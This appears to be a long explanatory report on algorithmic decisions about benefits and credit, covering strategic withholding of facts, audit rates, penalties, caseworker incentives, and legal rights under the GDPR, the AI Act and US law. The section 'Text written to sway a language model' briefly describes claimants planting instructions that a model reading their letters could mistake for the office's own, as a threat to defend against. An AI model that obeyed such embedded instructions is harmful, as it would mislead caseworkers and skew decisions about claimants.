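American colleges face this problem if they require a score from at least one of two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. Many applicants take both and may send only the better score, and a college can't distinguish them from applicants who took one test. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020) work out what a decision rule must look like when people can withhold information this way.

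Suppose a college wants to accept applicants with a high ACT score and no SAT score, but reject those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. Applicants in the second group could get in by withholding their SAT scores, so the college has to accept both groups or reject both. In the researchers' example, rejecting both causes fewer errors. The college therefore rejects applicants who did well on the ACT and never took the SAT, since it can't distinguish them from applicants hiding a low SAT score.

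A rule is *truthful* if leaving out facts never improves the result. Let $f$ be 1 for a favourable decision and 0 for an unfavourable one, and let $x'$ be a person's record $x$ with some facts removed. The rule must satisfy

$$f(x) \ge f(x').$$

Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every truthful rule amounts to a set of routes to a favourable decision. Each route requires a fixed list of facts, and people get the best result that any route gives them. The benefits office might clear a flagged claim if 12 months of payroll data show a low average income, or if a payslip explains the unusual month. Submitting an extra document can then improve a person's result but never worsen it. A points system also works if every fact can only add points and a missing fact counts as zero.

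The researchers tested this on four credit datasets. They deleted a fifth of the entries at random to imitate accidental gaps, then let simulated applicants withhold any information that hurt their applications. The ordinary method in the table uses a separate model for each combination of available facts. Half of the applicants in each dataset deserved approval, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

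| Dataset | Ordinary method, full reporting | Ordinary method, with withholding | Truthful rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.8% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| Germany | 63.1% | 50.8% | 63.9% |
| Poland | 67.0% | 51.1% | 65.9% |
| Taiwan | 66.5% | 59.0% | 64.8% |

In these tests, which used four facts per applicant, filling each gap with a typical value worked better, and in two datasets it matched the truthful rule. But when the researchers used all the available facts, withholding information reduced this method's accuracy to 50–52% in three of the four datasets. The simulated applicants knew the rules perfectly, so the loss of accuracy might be smaller with real applicants.

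Truthful rules can be hard on people with missing records, such as immigrants with no credit history. Krishnaswamy and colleagues regard this as partly unavoidable, because if someone could be accepted without providing any facts, everyone could be accepted by sending nothing. The benefits office can reduce the problem by asking the employer directly for the missing record. Claimants then can't hide a payslip, and those who never had one don't seem to be hiding it.

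### How often to check

Some claimants have no documents, so the office has to decide how often to check their word. Suppose a false statement about back pay gains the claimant $g$ if nobody checks it. The office checks a share $p$ of statements, and a caught liar loses the gain and pays a penalty $F$. On average, lying brings in

$$(1-p)g - pF.$$

This is negative, so that lying doesn't pay, when

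$$p > \frac{g}{g+F}.$$

If $g$ is 600 euros and $F$ is 1,500, the office must check more than 600/2,100, or about 29%, of these statements. For the 68 replies in the earlier example, that means 20 checks a month. With a penalty of only 50 euros, it would have to check 92%. If a lie kept the payments going for three months, $g$ would be 1,800 euros and the required rate would be 55%. If checks caught only 70% of lies, the required rate would rise from 29% to 41%. The calculation also assumes that claimants know the rate, so the office should publish it without revealing which statements it will check.

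Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, derive a more general condition, which reduces to this one when lying costs nothing and there is no honest way to get the same result. In their example, a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, who can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2. Being caught makes the applicant worse off by 2. If the lender catches 5% of fakes, faking costs $0.2 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.3$ on average, so the applicant fakes the statement. If it catches 40%, faking costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential instead. Any detection rate above 20% would be enough, so a lender doesn't have to ignore a useful fact just because it is easy to fake.

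Checking only the amounts people report may not be enough if the office also relies on how they classify those amounts. *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026) studies tax authorities that audit some kinds of business activity less than others. A firm can relabel ordinary spending as research and also report a profit just high enough to escape an audit in that category. To prevent this, the authority must check every report below a certain profit level, either with a full audit or with a cheaper check of the category. If it takes the categories on trust, it can do worse than if it had ignored them. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it let people avoid investigation just by ticking a box marked "back pay".

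Some organisations try to prevent gaming by keeping their rules secret. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) finds in a theoretical model that this can backfire when people base their behaviour on past rules instead. Partial disclosure may work better. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that some information can help qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to do the same. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) suggests recommending an action, such as paying off debt, instead of publishing the formula. In its model, the decision-maker is never worse off on average than under full secrecy or full disclosure, and the applicant is never worse off on average than with no advice. The office's rule on back pay is a simpler case, because a dishonest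 claimant who knows the rule still lacks a genuine payslip.

### Penalties that frighten honest people

The formula makes harsh penalties look attractive because they require fewer checks. With a penalty of 59,400 euros, the office could deter the same lie by checking just 1% of statements. But suppose an honest claimant believes a check would wrongly find them at fault one time in ten. Their average loss is 60 euros under either policy, but the smaller penalty means about a 3% chance of losing 2,100 euros, including the benefit, while the larger one means a 0.1% chance of losing 60,000. A household with no savings might reasonably say nothing rather than take the second risk.

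Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an organisation which doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties and few checks. Someone who also counted that harm would choose more checks and milder penalties. In one version of their model, the best penalty doesn't depend on how much people gain by lying, so a larger gain calls for more checks rather than harsher penalties. They also find that once checks are frequent enough to stop lying, further checks only harm honest applicants.

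Carer's Allowance, a British benefit for people who look after a disabled person, shows how this can go wrong. A carer who earns a penny over the weekly limit loses the whole week's payment, which was £83.30 in 2025, and debts can build up for years. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can add a £50 penalty if a carer negligently gives wrong information or fails to report a change without a reasonable excuse. *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) found that around 2017 staff began imposing this penalty unless they saw a reason not to. They imposed 30,129 penalties in 2023/24, in half of all overpayment cases. That year DWP issued only 75 of the larger penalties it uses for suspected fraud and referred 54 cases for prosecution.

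Sayce blamed the earnings-related debts mainly on unclear rules, which left carers unable to tell what they had to report. Some people entitled to the allowance didn't claim it after hearing what had happened to others, and some carers gave up their jobs. The review can't show how common this was, because it heard mostly from people with bad experiences. The debts probably frightened them more than the £50 did. The government has since promised to reassess the affected cases and reduce or refund debts, according to DWP's *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer's Allowance*.

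American tax audits provide broader evidence. Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners*, studied postal audits of people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers. They compared audited people with others who had similar risk scores but were not audited, partly by chance. Many of those audited lost the credit because they didn't reply or sent too little evidence, and audited people were less likely to claim it in later years. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2018) studied randomised audits and found that the chance of claiming fell by more than 6 percentage points within four years. Guyton and colleagues say their data can't separate fraud from confusion about the credit, whose official instructions run to 38 pages. Tax officials may therefore be wrong to count the fall in claims as successful deterrence.

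### When a helpful model rewards misreporting

People can have a reason to misreport even if the model is meant to serve them. In *The Model Selection Curse*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2018) study a person and a statistician who both want the best action for that person. The incentive to misreport comes from *model selection*, the step in which a statistical procedure chooses which facts to use. Many procedures drop a fact unless its apparent effect is large enough, to avoid mistaking noise for a pattern.

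Suppose a model recommends weekly hours of home care. People who live with others need 10 hours and people who live alone need 11, but the model has to learn this from one past client of each kind. The hours recorded for each client are one hour too low 80% of the time and four hours too high 20% of the time, so the errors average out to zero. The model uses the answer to "do you live alone?" only if the two records differ by at least five hours. Otherwise, it recommends their average to everyone.

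The true difference is one hour. The records can differ by five or more only if the one for the client living alone is too high, at 15, and the other is too low, at 9. In that case, someone who lives alone gets 15 hours by saying so, which is four too many, and nine by claiming to live with others, which is only two too few. In every other case their answer makes no difference. So a person who wants exactly the right amount of care does better by lying, because the model uses the answer only when random error makes it look more important than it is.

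In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, the incentive to misreport requires both noisy data and model selection. It disappears if errors are symmetric, meaning that overestimates and underestimates of the same size are equally likely. More data doesn't necessarily remove it unless the procedure's requirement for including a fact is also relaxed. Statisticians usually do relax that requirement as samples grow, but Eliaz and Spiegler leave open whether they relax it fast enough. The example is deliberately tiny and doesn't show that people misreport for this reason. An organisation can check its own model for the problem by taking the cases where an answer changed the recommendation and seeing whether the recommendations were too high or too low on average.

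### Staff with their own motives

Staff can also slant what they report, as the lending evidence on sales targets suggests. One remedy is to cap the adjustments they can make. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, analyses an organisation whose better-informed employee always wants a somewhat higher number than the organisation does. In one of Jia's examples, applied here to the benefits office, a caseworker's preferred adjustments are spread evenly between zero and 1,000 euros, and are always 100 euros higher than the office would want if it had the same information. The best cap is 800 euros. The office's typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared difference from its ideal figure, is 289 euros with no discretion, 100 with complete discretion and 93 with the cap. The cap therefore adds only a little to the benefit of letting the caseworker adjust the figure.

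A cap isn't always the best limit. If the caseworker always wants either 500 or 1,000 euros, the office should offer a choice between 400 and 900. The caseworker will pick the figure closer to the one they want, which is also the figure the office wants. If the office knows only the average adjustment that caseworkers will want, Jia shows that it can protect itself better against the worst case by drawing the cap at random and announcing it before the caseworker chooses. A random cap would be hard to explain to a claimant whose case drew a low one. Any cap should apply only to estimates, because a payslip that proves 900 euros of back pay is still correct even if the cap is 800.

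A second signature can stop a caseworker from clearing a friend's claim, but only if the second person examines the file. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes how overloaded reviewers tend to keep approving cases at the usual rate, either in batches with little examination or by relying on signals such as an applicant's reputation. Properly reviewing a random sample of adjustments may catch more than signing all of them. By the same deterrence formula, if dismissal would cost a caseworker 30,000 euros, checking 2% of cases would be enough to deter a dishonest favour worth 600 euros. But caseworkers who fear dismissal for an honest mistake may simply confirm every flag, so the office should punish invented facts but not estimates that turn out to be wrong.

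Tying staff pay to outcomes is difficult because staff decisions determine which outcomes are observed (the selective labels problem). If the office investigates only the claims it pays, a bonus for avoiding known errors would reward staff for stopping every claim. Any bonus should therefore depend on a random sample of all claims. Removing every personal motive may not be ideal either. According to *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), an employee whose preferences differ from the organisation's may gather more information than one who shares its goals. For example, a caseworker who is inclined to believe claimants might phone an employer when a neutral colleague would not.

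### Text written to sway a language model

If a language model reads claimants' letters, some people will write to influence the model. They might use confident or official-sounding language that adds no facts, or include instructions that the model could mistake for the office's own. They can also ask another model to write a convincing story about back pay. Writing a detailed letter used to take some effort, which may have discouraged casual lies, but now anyone can produce one in seconds.

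Trying to detect AI-written letters is a poor defence. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research in which popular detectors wrongly flagged most essays by non-native English speakers, while a simple prompt helped AI-written text evade them far more often. If reviewers can't tell who used AI, they have to treat every letter with suspicion, so even letters written without it take more work to review. Using AI also isn't evidence of lying, since the woman with the back pay might use it to translate her letter.

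It is safer to limit how the text can affect a decision. The language model could pick out each factual statement, quote the sentence it came from and list the record that would confirm it. The model should not be able to clear a claim or change a record, and the caseworker should see the original letter. The office can also test the model by rewriting the same facts in plain, emotional and legalistic styles. If the output changes, claimants who write well or have expert help will have an advantage.

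### What the safeguards cost and whom they shut out

| Safeguard | Main cost | Whom it can shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Require a document for every new fact | Mostly claimants' time | People paid in cash or whose employers won't cooperate |
| Check statements against employers' records | Setting up the link, then a few minutes per case | People whose employers' records are wrong |
| Investigate a random sample | Hours of staff time per case | Few people, if the office doesn't punish mistakes |
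| Impose heavy penalties | Little for the office | Honest people who fear a mistake, especially poor ones |
| Keep the rules secret | Almost nothing at first | People who don't know which facts to mention |
| Cap staff adjustments | Little | People with large but undocumented changes |
| Require a second signature | Up to twice the staff time | People who can't wait for a decision |
| Tie staff pay to outcomes | Investigating a random sample | People who look risky on paper, if only some errors count |
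| Screen for AI-written text | Little | Non-native speakers and people who use writing tools |

The options that are cheapest for the office often burden claimants the most. Requiring documents, for instance, could widen the gaps that unequal reply rates already cause between groups. Preventing errors can also be cheaper than investigating them. Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC)* reports that a tailored letter explaining an apparent mistake can prevent future errors, whereas audits are expensive and intimidating.

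For back pay, the benefits office could probably do without penalties for most claimants. Under the formula, the office must check every statement if $F$ is zero, but a quick question to the employer may be enough. At ten minutes each, asking employers about all 68 replies would take about 11 hours. Fully investigating 20 replies at three hours each would take 60 hours, and the office would still need the 1,500-euro penalty to deter lying. It could save full investigations for replies that conflict with the employer's answer and for people whose employers keep no reliable records.

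## What the law requires

The benefits office can choose among many safeguards, but the law requires it to have at least one. European and American laws give people various rights to correct their data, give their side of the case or have a person review the decision. The laws differ in when these rights apply, whether they bind public bodies, and how much a staff member must do before a decision no longer counts as automated.

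### European data protection law

Two parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, matter most to the woman with the back pay. One is Article 16, which requires an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data without undue delay and to complete incomplete data, if necessary by adding a statement from the person. The duty to correct covers a payroll entry recorded under the wrong month. The duty to complete covers an entry that is accurate but misleading, because she can add that 800 of the 1,700 euros were for work in the autumn. But Article 16 is about records and does not oblige the office to rerun the model or reopen a decision.

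Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. For contracts and consent, Article 22(3) requires the organisation to offer at least human intervention, a chance to express one's point of view, and a way to contest the decision. A benefits office would normally rely on a law instead, and that law must contain suitable safeguards of its own. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted those safeguards as including the same three rights.

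In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21, December 2023), a German credit agency, SCHUFA, gave a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and the bank made the decisions. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would lose legal protection, since the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to. So an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having a clerk act on the score. The Court did not define how strong the reliance must be.

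In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a customer could not get a mobile phone contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but describing how different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The Court tied this right to Article 22 because people need the explanation to challenge the decision.

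Neither ruling specifies what the office must build. The GDPR does not say whether people express their view in a form, a letter or a phone call, or whether they must be able to do so before the payment stops. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) trace the right to contest to both the GDPR and the EU Charter's guarantee of being heard, and find little guidance on how to turn these rules into system requirements. They interviewed 14 experts about a French model that predicts benefit fraud among 13 million households, of which about 100,000 a year face a detailed investigation. Courts could not hear everyone who might object to such a system, so the researchers expect agencies and other bodies outside the courts to work out most of what the rights mean in practice.

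Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including one that would make it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. An office should check the status of that proposal before it designs controls to fit the current text.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them, so the office's model would probably qualify. Three articles bear on controls:

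- Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also inform people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.
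- Article 86 gives a person whom such a decision significantly harms the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It gives no right to correct or contest anything.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the sections that contain Articles 14 and 26. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes benefits and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. The regulation attributes the delay to missing technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only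 one of the standards by October 2026. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time.

The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The article is not in the postponed sections, so the general date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that defines them is in a postponed section. A claimant could argue that the right to an explanation already exists, while an office could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. Until a court or the Commission settles this, the GDPR is the safer basis for demanding an explanation.

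Older systems may have even longer to comply. If a developer put one on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules generally apply only after a significant change to its design. The original Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but need not guarantee that anybody reaches a particular level. Another change, Article 4a, lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. The benefits office might use it to find out whether one ethnic group replies to its letters less often than another, although the article does not require the office to check.

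### Britain's new safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covered automated decisions, with four new articles that took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations can now make significant decisions without human involvement in many more situations, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations that do so must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

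Under the British Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make further rules about what counts as meaningful. The Act does not set a minimum review time or require the organisation to hear from the affected person before acting.

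### American hearings before benefits stop

American law has gone further on timing, at least for welfare, by requiring a hearing before payments stop. New York City had given welfare recipients seven days' notice, accepted a written statement and held a full hearing only after cutting off payments. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that this violated the constitutional right to due process, because an eligible recipient might have nothing to live on while waiting. The city had to let recipients speak, present evidence and question the witnesses against them before an impartial official, who had to give reasons for the decision. The Court did not think a written reply was enough, because many recipients could not write well enough to make their case.

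*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) limited how far that reasoning extends. George Eldridge had lost disability benefits without an oral hearing beforehand. The Court ruled for the government and set out three things to weigh:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the likely value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

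Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so the Court expected the average recipient to suffer less from an interruption. The agency's decision also rested mostly on doctors' written reports, which an oral hearing would do little to improve. Eldridge already had something close to an interactive control. The agency sent recipients its provisional conclusion with reasons, let them see the file, and accepted written replies and new evidence before it stopped payments.

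The parties in *Mathews* disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. The reversal rate ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on whether they counted all decisions or only those appealed to the last stage. The benefits office could have the same argument about its model, which wrongly flags 8% of all claims but is wrong about 53% of the claims it flags. The second figure is the relevant one for a rule about stopping flagged payments.

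### The Mathews test in the benefits office

The invented office is not subject to the American constitution, but the test is still useful for deciding how much procedure it owes people. The private interest is strong because the benefit depends on low income, as in *Goldberg*, and 600 euros a month may be most of what a household has for rent.

The risk of error is also high, and in the earlier example, writing to people first cut wrongful stops from 80 to 40. Three costs count on the other side. The two-week delay costs up to 21,000 euros in improper payments. If the five claims that caseworkers wrongly clear each continue for an extra month, they cost 3,000. Reading replies takes 34 hours, or 1,360 euros at an assumed 40 euros an hour. The cost for each wrongful stop avoided is therefore

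$$\frac{21{,}000 + 3{,}000 + 1{,}360}{40} = 634 \text{ euros}.$$

That is about one month's benefit, or less if the office recovers some of the overpayments. If a claimant whose benefit is wrongly stopped would otherwise wait two or three months for an appeal, the harm from missed rent plausibly exceeds that amount, even if the office later repays everything. So the test favours giving claimants notice and a chance to reply before the payments stop.

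The case for adding an oral hearing is less clear. Of the 68 people who replied, 23 failed to convince a caseworker, and eight of those have proper claims. Three-hour hearings for all 23 would cost 2,760 euros in staff time, and two more weeks of payments on the 15 improper claims would cost up to 4,500 euros. If the hearings saved four of the eight proper claims, each claim saved would cost about 1,815 euros, or three months' benefit. The woman's dispute depends on a payslip, much as *Mathews* depended on medical reports, so a hearing would add little for her. It would add more for someone paid in cash, because the caseworker has to decide whether to believe that person's account.

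Courts do not do this arithmetic, and the three factors have no agreed weights. An American welfare agency could not use the arithmetic to avoid hearings anyway, because *Mathews* distinguished *Goldberg* and did not overrule it. The two cases do not help people challenge a private lender or an online platform, since due process binds only the government.

### Credit reports

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets people dispute, free of charge, any mistake they find in a private credit bureau's report about them. The bureau must normally investigate within 30 days, and must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. If this doesn't resolve the dispute, the person can add a short statement to their file.

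Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, estimates the number of disputes at about 8 million a year, or 4% of people with active credit, at a cost of 5 to 10 dollars each. Those figures suggest that organisations can offer a right to correct data without being overwhelmed. But the right covers only the record, and a lender does not have to reconsider a refusal after the bureau corrects it. The lender must give its main reasons for a refusal, such as too much debt for the applicant's income, but the applicant cannot test whether correcting a disputed debt would have changed the decision. Scoring models also do not have to take account of the statement on file.

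### California and Colorado from January 2027

Two American states have rules that cover more than credit decisions, and both sets take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them. California's privacy regulations cover decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care, but only those made by businesses above certain size or data thresholds, so they would not apply to a benefits office. A covered business must explain the system before using it. With some exceptions, it must also let people either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The regulations apply only if the technology substantially replaces human decision-making.

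Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). In May the state replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which covers any system whose output has more than a trivial influence on an important decision, even if a person makes that decision. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the organisation must describe the system's role in plain language and explain the affected person's rights. The person can then have inaccurate data corrected, though not opinions, predictions or scores, and can obtain "meaningful human review", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

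The woman with the back pay could use these rights only after losing her money, if at all. The law covers public benefits but excludes activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention, and an office might describe its model that way. The law also binds only persons "doing business in Colorado", and it is unclear whether that includes a government agency.

Enforcement also looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, generally after giving the organisation 60 days to correct a fixable violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, which funds less than half of one full-time post.

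Much of the detail depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. The state's Department of Law issued an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The department had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date.

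### When human involvement is meaningful

All these laws have to distinguish a person who makes a decision from one who only signs it. The table shows how each law does this. For the GDPR, it uses guidance that European regulators adopted in 2018, because Article 22 does not define the distinction.

| Law | What the person needs or must do | Effect of meeting the test |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Authority and competence to change the decision; considers all the relevant data | Article 22 no longer applies, unless an earlier score counts as the decision |
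| British law | "Meaningful" involvement, judged partly by the extent of profiling | The special safeguards no longer apply |
| AI Act | Competence, training, authority and support; ability to disregard or reverse the output | The organisation meets one duty among several |
| California | Knows how to interpret the output; analyses it along with other relevant information; can change the decision | The automated-decision rules no longer apply |
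| Colorado | Can change the decision; is trained; considers available primary evidence; knows the main factors behind the output; does not default to it | The person has received the review the law promises |

Almost every row includes authority and, in some form, information beyond the score. Under any of these tests, a caseworker's review is a formality if they have two minutes per flag, see only the payroll figures that the model used, and need a manager's permission to clear anybody. A caseworker who reads the payslip, can restore the payment and records a reason has a good claim to meaningful involvement. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court considered whether human involvement was meaningful in the case of Uber drivers who had lost their accounts after automated fraud signals. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not shown their role to be much more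 than symbolic.

The tests are hard to apply to a caseworker who has the power, the time and the file but confirms 149 of 150 flags. None of them sets a minimum rate of disagreement, and none should, because a reviewer should seldom disagree with a very accurate model. But more than half the flags in this office are wrong, so confirming nearly all of them is good evidence that the caseworker defaults to the model's output. An office could defend itself better if it asked caseworkers to record what they know before they see the score, as the input form described earlier does.

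Under the GDPR, British law and the Californian rules, meaningful involvement by staff removes the special rights of the person affected, which creates an awkward incentive. An office might add a conscientious caseworker and then tell the woman that she has no right under those rules to express her view, even though the caseworker does not know about the back pay. *SCHUFA* limits this in the EU where staff rely heavily on a score, and the right to correct data remains in any case. Colorado avoids the problem by giving people rights whether or not staff took part.

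None of the tests measures whether involving a person makes decisions more accurate. The bail judges discussed earlier had full authority to depart from the algorithm, and most of them did worse than the algorithm. A legal duty to involve a person can be justified on other grounds, such as having someone who must listen and answer, but complying with it doesn't prove that an office makes fewer errors.

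### Access to evidence in 168 legal cases

People also need to see what a decision rested on before they can contest it. Stewart studied how much this matters by collecting 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, on subjects from hiring to welfare. The cases came from legal databases, American regulators' published enforcement actions, academic surveys, journalism and campaign groups' lists. The database searches produced about 800 initial results. In each of the 168 cases, an algorithm played a material part in harming somebody, someone brought a formal challenge, and the case had either a documented outcome or enough history to classify.

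Full access meant obtaining the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant seeing outputs or patterns in them. A case counted as a success if it ended in a judgment or regulatory finding against the organisation, a court order, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate among resolved cases |
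|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six claims that failed despite full access concerned online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post. Evidence could not help those claimants because the law did not recognise their claims.

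Claimants succeeded in 93% of cases with some access and 9% without, but the second figure rests on only 11 cases. One success in 11 is statistically compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 41%. The count also varies within the paper. Other tables show 13 resolved cases without access, and its list of cases has 14, including disputes with Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn that the main text treats as having had access. Counting those three as cases without access would lower the rate only from 9% to 7%, because the claimants lost them all.

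Uber and Lyft drivers lost three of the 11 cases, and the case list attributes those losses to arbitration, which kept the disputes out of court. Better evidence about the algorithm would not have removed that obstacle. The only success, over California's mass lockout of people claiming unemployment benefits, came through public outcry and political pressure.

How the cases were selected probably inflates the other figure. Regulators mostly publish actions that ended in a finding or a settlement, so a sample of published actions contains mostly successes, usually by agencies that can demand evidence. The coding could also inflate the figure. In borderline cases, claimants who could make a specific, testable allegation were coded as having partial access, and those who could make only a general one were coded as having none. Claimants with strong cases are more likely to have something specific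 to allege. One researcher did all the coding, though a second pass over 50 cases two weeks later gave the same access code in 47.

Stewart accepts that the association "almost certainly reflects selection effects" and does not claim that access causes success. The remaining argument is that it is unfair for a claim to fail because the claimant could never see the evidence. *Louis v. SafeRent* shows what access can reveal. A landlord who used an automated tenant score turned down a woman with a housing voucher. According to Stewart, documents from the lawsuit showed that the score penalised past evictions without distinguishing tenants at fault from tenants whose landlords had retaliated against them. The case settled for $2.275 million.

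Stewart proposes making the option of testing the model, described earlier, a legal right, so that people could make such discoveries without a lawsuit. A person could submit up to 50 altered versions of their data within 30 days of a refusal. No law described here grants this right. For fraud detection, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests, so the woman with the back pay would probably need an adviser to run them for her.

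## Who answers for the decision

Suppose the benefits office stops the woman's payments, and an appeal later shows that the extra 800 euros was back pay. Responsibility for causing the mistake, explaining it to her and paying for it may lie with different people. A developer may have left out a field for back pay, a caseworker may have to explain the decision, and the office will have to pay her the money it withheld.

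*The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) describes one common view of accountability as being open to a demand for justification, and perhaps to a sanction if the justification falls short. According to Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher the paper cites, people can be accountable without being to blame. They may have to answer for what their subordinate, dog or machine did. So the office can owe the woman an explanation and a refund even if nobody there was careless.

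It also matters who is entitled to the explanation. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which political scientists found highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly accountable to the people its decisions affect. A caseworker whose manager counts closed cases can be in the same position, accountable to the manager for every hour of work but never accountable to a claimant.

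| Arrangement | Who may have caused a wrong stop | Who should explain it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flag stops the payment automatically | Whoever built the model, supplied the data or set the threshold | The office's managers | The woman until the office refunds her, then the office |
| A caseworker may override the flag | The same people, and the caseworker if a reasonable check would have revealed the back pay | The caseworker for the case, managers for the system | As above, but the caseworker also risks discipline |
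| The woman may add facts | The same people, and the woman if she knew what mattered and could easily have said so | The office, including why it rejected her reply or acted without one | As above, but the office may try to leave the loss with her |

Each control adds a possible cause of a wrong decision without removing the existing ones. The model still has no field for back pay after the office gives caseworkers an override button. But people often reason as though the last person who could have stepped in were the only cause.

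### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the idea to people who had little control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made the accident worse, but managers had known about the clogged filters that set it off, and the control room's designers had created a layout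 that misled the operators.

After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver had been looking down, so again the person nearest the accident had made a real mistake.

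Elish also gives a counterexample, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and plaintiffs blamed the manufacturer. The technicians couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had already assigned fault after months of inquiries by the time the public heard about the overdoses. A handful of well-known accidents can't show how often operators take undeserved blame, but the contrast suggests that it is more likely when they appear to have had a chance to intervene. An override button creates that appearance even if the caseworker has two minutes per claim and sees only the model's data.

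### Whether oversight excuses bad systems

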